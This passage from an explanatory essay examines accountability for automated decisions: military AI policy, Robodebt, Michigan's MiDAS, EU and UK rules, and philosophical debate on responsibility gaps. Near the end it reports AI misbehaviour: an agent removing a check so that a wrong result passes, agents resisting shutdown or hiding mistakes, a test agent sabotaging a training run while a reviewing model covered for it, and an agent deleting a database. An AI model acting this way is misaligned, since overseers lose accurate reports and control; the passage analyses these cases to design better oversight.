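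The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military uses a tool. A company answers to its owners and customers, not to voters, and commanders can't plan around software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't rebut Amodei's, because a lawful use can still be unreliable. In principle, the directive's tests and reviews should keep an unreliable model out of a weapon whatever the contract allows. Anthropic's refusal added a second check, run by people who know the model well but know much less about military operations. The value of that check depends on how well the Pentagon's process works, which outsiders can't see.

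On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar Pentagon contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. A district court in California granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measures. In late April the Congressional Research Service described that refusal as undoing the injunction.

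NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

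Barring companies from switching off their models protects soldiers from losing a system during a battle, and from an enemy who breaks into a company and uses its controls. It also removes a way of stopping a faulty system. If a company discovered at midnight that an update had made its model confuse buses with troop carriers, it could warn the Pentagon but not switch the model off. The harm would continue until someone with authority acted on the warning. The Pentagon therefore needs its own means of stopping every such system, and staff who can use it at any hour.

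### What Congress would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the bill encourages the military to use autonomous weapons but would put much of the directive into law. A defence secretary could then no longer remove those checks by rewriting a policy.

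The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. A separate section would require the Pentagon to study whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills, which was Bainbridge's worry about plant operators.

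These demands would be easier to check than "appropriate" judgement. Records of each targeting decision would help investigators establish why a weapon attacked the wrong vehicle, and a database of near misses might reveal a fault before it killed anyone. But the requirement for supervision could conflict with one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons, that they can operate where an enemy has jammed communications. An operator can't supervise or stop a drone she has lost contact with, so unless the Pentagon reads the rule loosely, the drone would have to stop attacking, and an enemy could defeat it by jamming.

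Better rules would also need people to enforce them. The bill gives a large role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the efforts in Congress but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

The House version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave most of the details to the department. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's. A later draft dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal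 Year 2027* (2026), provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The final act may differ considerably from what the Senate committee approved in June.

### The talks in Geneva

An American law would not bind other armed forces. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban, partly on moral grounds. The United States opposes a ban, and argued in a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

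In 2017 the talks in Geneva moved from an informal meeting to a formal group of government experts. The group has considered proposals for political declarations and for regulating the weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November 2023 the United States issued its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024. Such a declaration does not legally bind the states that endorse it.

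Binding rules would have to specify what a person must approve. Requiring approval of each target would prohibit many existing missile defences, which have to fire before a person could give it. Requiring only "appropriate" judgement would allow nearly everything the United States permits now. Limits on the area, duration and types of target would fall between the two. Other countries would struggle to verify compliance with these limits, however, because the same drone can operate with or without a person choosing its targets, and a software update can switch it between the two modes.

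## How do public agencies delegate decisions about people?

Public agencies use computers to decide who gets a benefit, who owes money and who has committed fraud. Many of these systems are much simpler than an AI agent or an autonomous weapon, because they apply a few fixed rules and someone could list in advance everything they might do. They can still go badly wrong, as official inquiries in Australia and Michigan found.

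### How averaging created debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, and recipients reported that income every fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, usually a year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

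Suppose a woman has no job for the first 13 fortnights of a year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work, and correctly reports an income of zero. The program spreads her A$26,000 for the year evenly over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) With an income of A$1,000 she would have qualified for only A$50, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

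Income averaging tends to create debts because people claim benefits when they earn little, and averaging moves income from the fortnights when they were working into the fortnights when they were on benefits. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the official inquiry, found that almost nobody who had income earned the same amount throughout (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

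Recipients could correct the figure by sending payslips or bank statements, but some of the debts dated back to 2010. If someone didn't send enough evidence, the program treated the average as fact and issued a debt. The government could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

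### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. According to the inquiry's account, quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

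Once the scheme was running, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The inquiry counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that those decisions did not consider the relevant law. The Department of Human Services neither appealed the rulings it lost nor changed its method.

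The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the scheme's usability and transparency in *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) but accepted that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. In November 2019, the government abandoned debts based only on averaging, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke the law.

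The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

The averaging rule was the root of the damage. A clerk applying it by hand would have calculated the same false debt of A$5,850, but would have produced far fewer false debts. Before the scheme, an officer made basic checks and then decided whether to send a letter, and the department intervened in only about 20,000 cases a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. At the old pace, the department would have needed over 21 years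 to reach 433,000 people, and somebody would probably have stopped the scheme long before then.

Removing the officer's check also made it easier for false debts to get through, because recipients now had to disprove the average. The department could have avoided this problem and kept most of the speed. A program that used tax records only to find discrepancies, and then requested fortnightly figures from employers, would have been just as automated but would not have produced false income figures.

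### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The penalties could be four times the disputed amount, and the state collected them by taking wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. After complaints, the agency reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from that period. The agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

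| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases found an error rate of 93%, and people still quote that figure. The final review covered nearly twice as many cases, so its rate of 85% is the better estimate.

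In most of the reversed cases, the agency still held that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but accepted that they had not meant to commit fraud. Comparing wage records may reveal an overpayment, but the records contain little evidence of whether somebody intended to deceive the agency, so MiDAS usually lacked the facts needed to determine fraud.

The investigators' cases had about half the reversal rate, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so they may have been different from the start. Even so, 44% is an appalling reversal rate for fraud accusations that a person had supposedly looked at. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain it. Partway through its review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 fraud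 findings. In 72% of these reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and wrongly concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Among the cases that were not reversed because of averaging, the agency still reversed about 20%. In 15% of all reversals, it had reached the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% it considered information that had arrived after the decision. So averaging caused most of the errors in these cases, and deciding before hearing from the person caused many of the others. The share due to averaging may be somewhat too high, because the agency also reversed cases when an employer failed to supply weekly wages, and some of those people may have committed fraud. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings,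 but staff offer little protection against a bad rule if they follow it, so ending the averaging probably mattered at least as much.

### An average that the law requires

Averaging is sometimes appropriate. The US Social Security Administration averages earnings to calculate every retirement pension. It takes a worker's 35 highest-earning years, adjusts them for wage growth, converts the total into a monthly average and applies a formula. Computers can do this reliably because Congress defined the pension by that average. Employers report the earnings every year, and workers can check their records long before they retire.

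In 2024 the Social Security Administration's inspector general reported that the agency had paid almost $8.6 trillion in benefits in fiscal years 2015 to 2022, of which about $71.8 billion, or 0.84%, was improper. This covers all the agency's benefits, including those where staff do much of the work. The error rate has been roughly ten times as high in Supplemental Security Income, a smaller benefit that depends on a person's current income and savings. The agency makes far fewer errors when it already has the facts it needs than when poor people have to report changes every month.

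The 0.84% measures errors in payment amounts, not in deciding who was disabled. It is a small share of a very large sum, and the agency may demand thousands of dollars back from an overpaid pensioner years later. But the estimate comes from random samples of cases, so it doesn't depend on complaints. Michigan had no comparable figure while MiDAS was running, or at least did not act on one.

### When does a score count as a decision?

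Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

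Article 22 would probably have applied to Robodebt, since software issued many of the debts by itself. To use the exception for public bodies, the government would have had to pass a law authorising the process, which would have forced officials to defend averaging in public.

An agency could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "approve" on everything the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every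 time.

The court wanted to prevent a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Loi and Spielkamp worry about the same gap in public administration, where citizens may be entitled to answers from the official who used a program but not from the manager who imposed it or the company that built it.

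The ruling concerned a private loan, but its reasoning suggests that a fraud score can also count as the decision even when an official signs every letter. It is less clear how heavily officials must rely on the score for this to apply. If they follow it in 95% of cases, they may be approving whatever they see, or the score may be right that often. To tell which, an agency would have to test how often its officials reject scores that are wrong. Michigan's investigators might well have counted as meaningful human involvement on paper, but 44% of the findings in their cases didn't survive review.

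### A duty of oversight that starts in 2027

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

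These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any agency that uses AI to decide on benefits.

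Even once the EU AI Act applies, it will probably not cover systems like Robodebt. The act's introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, because it covers any automated processing of personal data. The AI Act also depends on reviewers noticing errors, and tired reviewers miss most of them.

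### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to automate most significant decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must also tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and should still cover many decisions about disability benefits. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it.

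The change is smaller than it sounds for British benefits offices, because a separate law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions since 1998 if an official is responsible for running it. The larger change is that organisations in Britain can usually automate a decision and correct mistakes when people object, whereas those in the EU must first fit the decision into one of the exceptions. The British approach makes it easier to automate routine decisions that nobody disputes. But under either system, a person usually has to realise that something is wrong and ask for help, so much of the protection depends on how many people do.

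### Approval beforehand or appeal afterwards

A check before the decision can prevent the harm, and it also protects people who would never complain. It can cost little compared with the sums at stake. If checking each of the 433,000 people's Robodebt claims had taken 20 minutes at A$100 an hour, the checks would have cost about A$14 million, less than 1% of the amount the government claimed. But officials would have needed each person's actual fortnightly earnings to compare with the average calculated from annual income; without those figures, they could only have confirmed that the arithmetic was correct.

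An appeal brings in someone who knows the facts and has a strong reason to find any mistake. It also requires no extra work from the agency in cases that nobody disputes. People who appeal often succeed. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that reached them, counting disputes of every kind. Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, an item in an activist newspaper, reports a similar figure for Australian welfare debts at one stage of Robodebt. Of 2,699 appeals, the tribunal had set aside 960 debts and varied 132, or 40%. Some of these appeals succeeded because of financial hardship, not miscalculation.

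Michigan's figures are strong evidence that people often don't appeal even when they have a good case. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7% of the total. The agency later reversed roughly 44,000, or 70%, of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have accounted for only about a tenth of all reversals.

Some people don't appeal because they never received the letter, can't find old payslips, or assume the government must be right. Others pay because they are afraid or because the debt is too small to be worth disputing. The Federal Court of Australia noted in 2021 that many people on benefits were marginalised or vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge a debt. Appeals therefore tend to help people with time, records and confidence, while the poorest are more likely to be left with the agency's mistakes. Appeals also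 miss nearly all errors in the claimant's favour, since few people challenge a payment that is too high.

Winning an appeal may not change the outcome. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some newer automated assessments in Australia can only order another assessment, which the system also decides. If a faulty rule produced the first result, the second will probably be the same.

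An agency can make appeals more useful by not collecting a disputed debt until the dispute is settled, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended. The commission also wanted the tribunal to publish its important first-level rulings on social security, and the agencies to bring them to the attention of senior officials. Under Robodebt, each successful appeal cancelled or changed one person's debt while the program went on issuing others by the same method, income averaging. With these changes, a ruling against averaging could have helped everyone whose debt was calculated that way.

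For people who never appeal, the best protection is probably for someone outside the agency to check randomly chosen decisions regularly. The check can be small when errors are common. If an auditor had taken 100 of Michigan's unappealed fraud findings at random, about 70 would have been wrong, and the chance of finding fewer than 50 would have been negligible. Loi and Spielkamp argue that auditors can hold an agency to account on the public's behalf, even when the public can't see the details. The auditor has to examine the rule as well as the program, because Robodebt's software could have passed a technical test by dividing every income correctly by 26.

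The royal commission recommended that Australia consider creating an audit body of this kind and a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In April 2026, a writer in The New Daily complained that neither existed yet. Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, views the reforms made so far more favourably. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

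## Who answers for an outcome no one approved?

Investigators could trace Robodebt's false debts to an averaging rule and the officials who adopted it. If a system learns to do a task on its own, there may be no such rule to find. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines would therefore cause harms for which no one could fairly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

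### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. Ordinary machines fit this principle because their instructions pass control from the maker to the user. A woman who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because candles aren't supposed to explode.

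Matthias thinks learning machines can cause harm that nobody had enough control over to answer for. In one of his examples, a set of lifts adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Nobody can supervise a large group of lifts in real time, and simpler programs can't do the job as well. Matthias therefore expects society to keep using such machines and these harms to become more common.

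He makes two remarks in footnotes that matter a good deal for the later debate. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point. He also dismisses statistics about how well lifts usually perform, because they don't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail.

Most of today's AI agents don't retrain themselves while they work, so that part of the argument doesn't apply well to them. But the argument depends mainly on unpredictability, and developers still can't predict what an agent will do with an unfamiliar request.

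Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armies owe their enemies at least that much respect, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes. He then rules out each candidate:

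- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. Even if they didn't, they no longer control a machine that learns from experience, much as parents don't control their grown children.
- The commander sent the aircraft out, but her orders did not determine which target it chose.
- The machine can't be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishing it would require that it can suffer.

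Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to bear responsibility themselves. He thinks that if an army simply declared the commander responsible, it would risk punishing her for something she couldn't control. He also doesn't think human approval necessarily solves the problem, since a pilot may have to rely on an AI system's account of what is in front of him. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 relied on a machine in much the same way.

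Sparrow accepts that existing weapons resemble artillery, where the commander takes responsibility for the risk that a shell lands in the wrong place. His argument applies only when a machine "really" chooses its targets, and he admits that he can't say precisely what this involves. The disagreement is therefore over whether a machine's choice means the commander is no longer responsible for the deaths, or only makes them harder to predict.

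### Answering for a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that there is still a link between the commander and the outcome. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would reliably bring it about, and it would not happen without the order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region doesn't control which target it bombs, but she controls whether anyone there faces a risk of being bombed, since there would be no risk if she kept the drone at home.

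Control over a risk seems to be enough for responsibility. Himmelreich imagines a killer who uses a machine that will kill one of two people at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

A commander normally has better intentions than a killer, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. If the decision was reasonable, the head doesn't deserve blame, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable.

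If Himmelreich is right, failure rates, which Matthias dismissed as irrelevant to responsibility, are much of what a principal has to answer for. The manager who lets a system issue refunds of up to $50 can't explain each refund, but she can explain why she chose that limit, what tests she asked for and how many mistakes she expected. Himmelreich argues only that she has enough control, but responsibility also requires her to know roughly what she is risking. If the developer misled her about the failure rate, the developer should answer for at least part of the harm.

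*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies the gap in another way. Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If someone can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If nobody can, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then the demand to blame somebody was misplaced and there is still no gap. Tigard also suggests that it may sometimes make sense to hold a machine responsible in a limited way.

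The argument would not satisfy a widow whose husband died because of an automated system's error. Even if she has no good reason to blame anyone, she can reasonably ask what happened and who will support her children. Danaher cites a report for the European Commission that separates these demands. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame, an accountability gap if nobody can give a public account of the harm, and a compensation gap if nobody will pay for it.

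Himmelreich's argument closes the accountability gap in most cases, because somebody nearly always decided to use the system. It often leaves a culpability gap, but so do many accidents that don't involve AI. This gap seems acceptable as long as someone took reasonable care.

### When a gap is welcome

Danaher goes further and thinks that some responsibility gaps are good, because they can relieve people of tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, will fail the other. She may feel guilty for years, and other people may blame her unfairly. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher argues that this spares people only if they don't then look for a human to blame.

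Danaher's conditions are that the machine is reliable and takes account of the values in conflict, and that people keep making enough hard choices themselves to remain good at it. One objection is that somebody still chose the machine, and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for the outcome. Danaher replies that choosing a good arbitrator is a different act from deciding the case, and that a person can be blameless for choosing the arbitrator even if its decision leaves someone wronged.

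That reply works for the doctor, but it excuses very few of the failures of automated systems so far. Nobody faced a tragic choice when an agent deleted PocketOS's database or when Robodebt billed people for debts they didn't owe. Danaher also discusses the worry that companies will use complicated algorithms to hide their own part in a harm, which critics call agency laundering. A company would have a strong incentive to describe an ordinary failure as a tragic choice.

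### Control that follows reasons

Engineers could design systems so that somebody remains responsible throughout, rather than leaving responsibility to be assigned after a harm. In debates about weapons, this is the aim of "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats used for years without agreeing on its meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two necessary conditions for such control.

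The first condition for meaningful control is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour has to change when the relevant human reasons or facts change. One program seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by a similar coincidence would not be under meaningful control, however well it did in tests.

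The second condition, tracing, is that any outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let her do her duty in an emergency. If she couldn't have found a fault, responsibility may pass to the engineers or inspectors she relied on.

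The loss of Grigorev's database met only one of these conditions. Tracking failed because he wanted to delete duplicates, but the agent's command followed an old file instead. Tracing was easily satisfied because he had decided to let the agent run the command. He could therefore be responsible for a system that he did not control in the full sense.

On this theory, a human's presence isn't enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject control that amounts to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The system also doesn't have to follow the reasons of the person watching it, and may instead follow those of its designers or of lawmakers. The theory leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so people can accept both conditions and still disagree about whether a particular system meets them. A system under meaningful control can also serve a bad purpose.

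### The nearest person

In practice, too much blame often falls on one person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents she studied, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators took the blame and the technology's reputation stayed largely intact. Her case studies don't show how often this happens, but they explain why it does. The operator was there and touched the controls last, while the designers' decisions were years old and harder to see.

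In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators faulted her inattention and Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

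Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that nearly always worked, and Bainbridge had warned that people do this kind of task badly. Danaher cites Elish's work as a reason not to rush to fill responsibility gaps, because people who do may blame the wrong person.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much an operator contributes. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no decision that could equally well go either way has an entropy of one bit, and a decision that is certain has none. If X is the operator's decision and Y is the system's recommendation, her share is

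H(X | Y) / H(X)

Her share is the uncertainty about her decision that remains after the recommendation is known, divided by the uncertainty before anyone sees it. If the recommendation always determines what she does, her share is zero.

Suppose an official decides 1,000 benefit claims, and a program recommends paying 500 and refusing 500. She overrules 25 recommendations of each kind, or one in 20. She still pays half the claims, so the uncertainty in her decisions, H(X), is one bit. Knowing the program's recommendations reduces that uncertainty to −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95), or about 0.29 bits, so her share of the responsibility is 29%.

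| How often she departs from the program | Her share |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| Never | 0% |

The measure describes an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular mistake. It also measures independence, not quality. An official who ignored the program and tossed a coin would score 100%. A careful expert who checked every claim and agreed with an accurate program would score close to zero, just like a colleague who never read the files. If an official approves everything, both parts of the fraction are zero and the measure is undefined.

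The score would therefore be a poor way to assign blame, but a low one is a good reason to doubt that the person listed as the decision-maker is deciding much. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had people do a classification task with help from programs of varying quality. The share of responsibility that the model predicted correlated strongly with the share people actually had, and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better program to help them. They relied on it too little, so their share was larger than it should have been.

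### A delegate with nothing to lose

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, from August 2026, places the problem before any harm occurs, when the agent is choosing how to act. In its example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen an error tolerance or remove the check that revealed the fault, and the run would finish without the scientists knowing that the result was wrong. Fear for her career might stop a human researcher from taking this shortcut, but an agent has no career to lose, even if it can predict the consequences.

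Giving agents such a stake on purpose would be risky, because an agent that wanted to keep its authority might resist being shut down or hide its mistakes.

Companies already delegate to people who could never repay the harm they cause. The technician who missed one server at Knight Capital could not have covered a loss of over $460 million. He could still lose his job, and a personal stake like that can influence someone before they act, even if they can't pay for the harm later. But the gap between what he could lose and what the company lost shows a limit to how much a personal stake can do.

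Suppose a shortcut saves an employee trouble worth $100 to him but has a one-in-10,000 chance of costing his company $100 million. The company's expected loss is $10,000, so he shouldn't take the shortcut. But if the most he can lose is a job worth $200,000, his own expected loss is only $20, and fear of the consequences won't stop him, though his conscience might. The larger the possible harm, the smaller the share of it any employee stands to bear. Having something to lose also does little to prevent honest mistakes, and nobody has suggested that Knight's technician missed the server on purpose.

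The difference between people and agents matters most for deliberate shortcuts with moderate consequences. For the worst harms, companies already rely on separate approvals and hard limits, because no employee has enough to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* recommends much the same for agents. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one to review it, and the reviewer needs different information or a different task. A second model may not be independent enough. In a simulated test by Anthropic, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI model reviewing its work did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

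Liability affects an agent's next action only if the threat of paying has already led the company that deployed the agent to install a control that blocks that action. So although these companies have something to lose, making them liable may not be enough.

### Who pays?

Companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming the machine. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund, so Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that Air Canada was responsible for everything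 on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal found the airline careless, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a company has been careful. But it illustrates a complaint in *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) that companies can use the word "autonomous" to make a failure sound explained without naming anyone who caused it. People chose the system's objectives and permissions, and decided to release it.

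Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts much of the responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driving seat to a company. While an authorised car drives itself, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. The company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator, which can fine it, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it should have disclosed.

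Under a 2018 law that predates the act, the car's insurer, rather than this company, compensates people hurt while the car drives itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to prove why the software failed. The person in the seat remains responsible for things like insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car asks her to take over and gives her enough time. That could create a smaller crumple zone if what counts as enough time is too short for someone who has been reading a book.

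The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older products. Manufacturers are strictly liable, meaning that an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because of what it learned after the sale or a faulty update.

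Injured people often can't prove that a complex system was defective, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Manufacturers keep some defences. In most countries, one is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which makers of unpredictable systems will presumably argue often.

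Many of the harms that AI agents have caused so far fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or lost data that they don't use for work. The directive would not cover PocketOS's lost database, Moffatt's refund or a wrongly refused loan. For those losses, people have to rely on contracts or prove that somebody was negligent under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but Medsker and Virmani note that it has been withdrawn.

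### What insurers will cover

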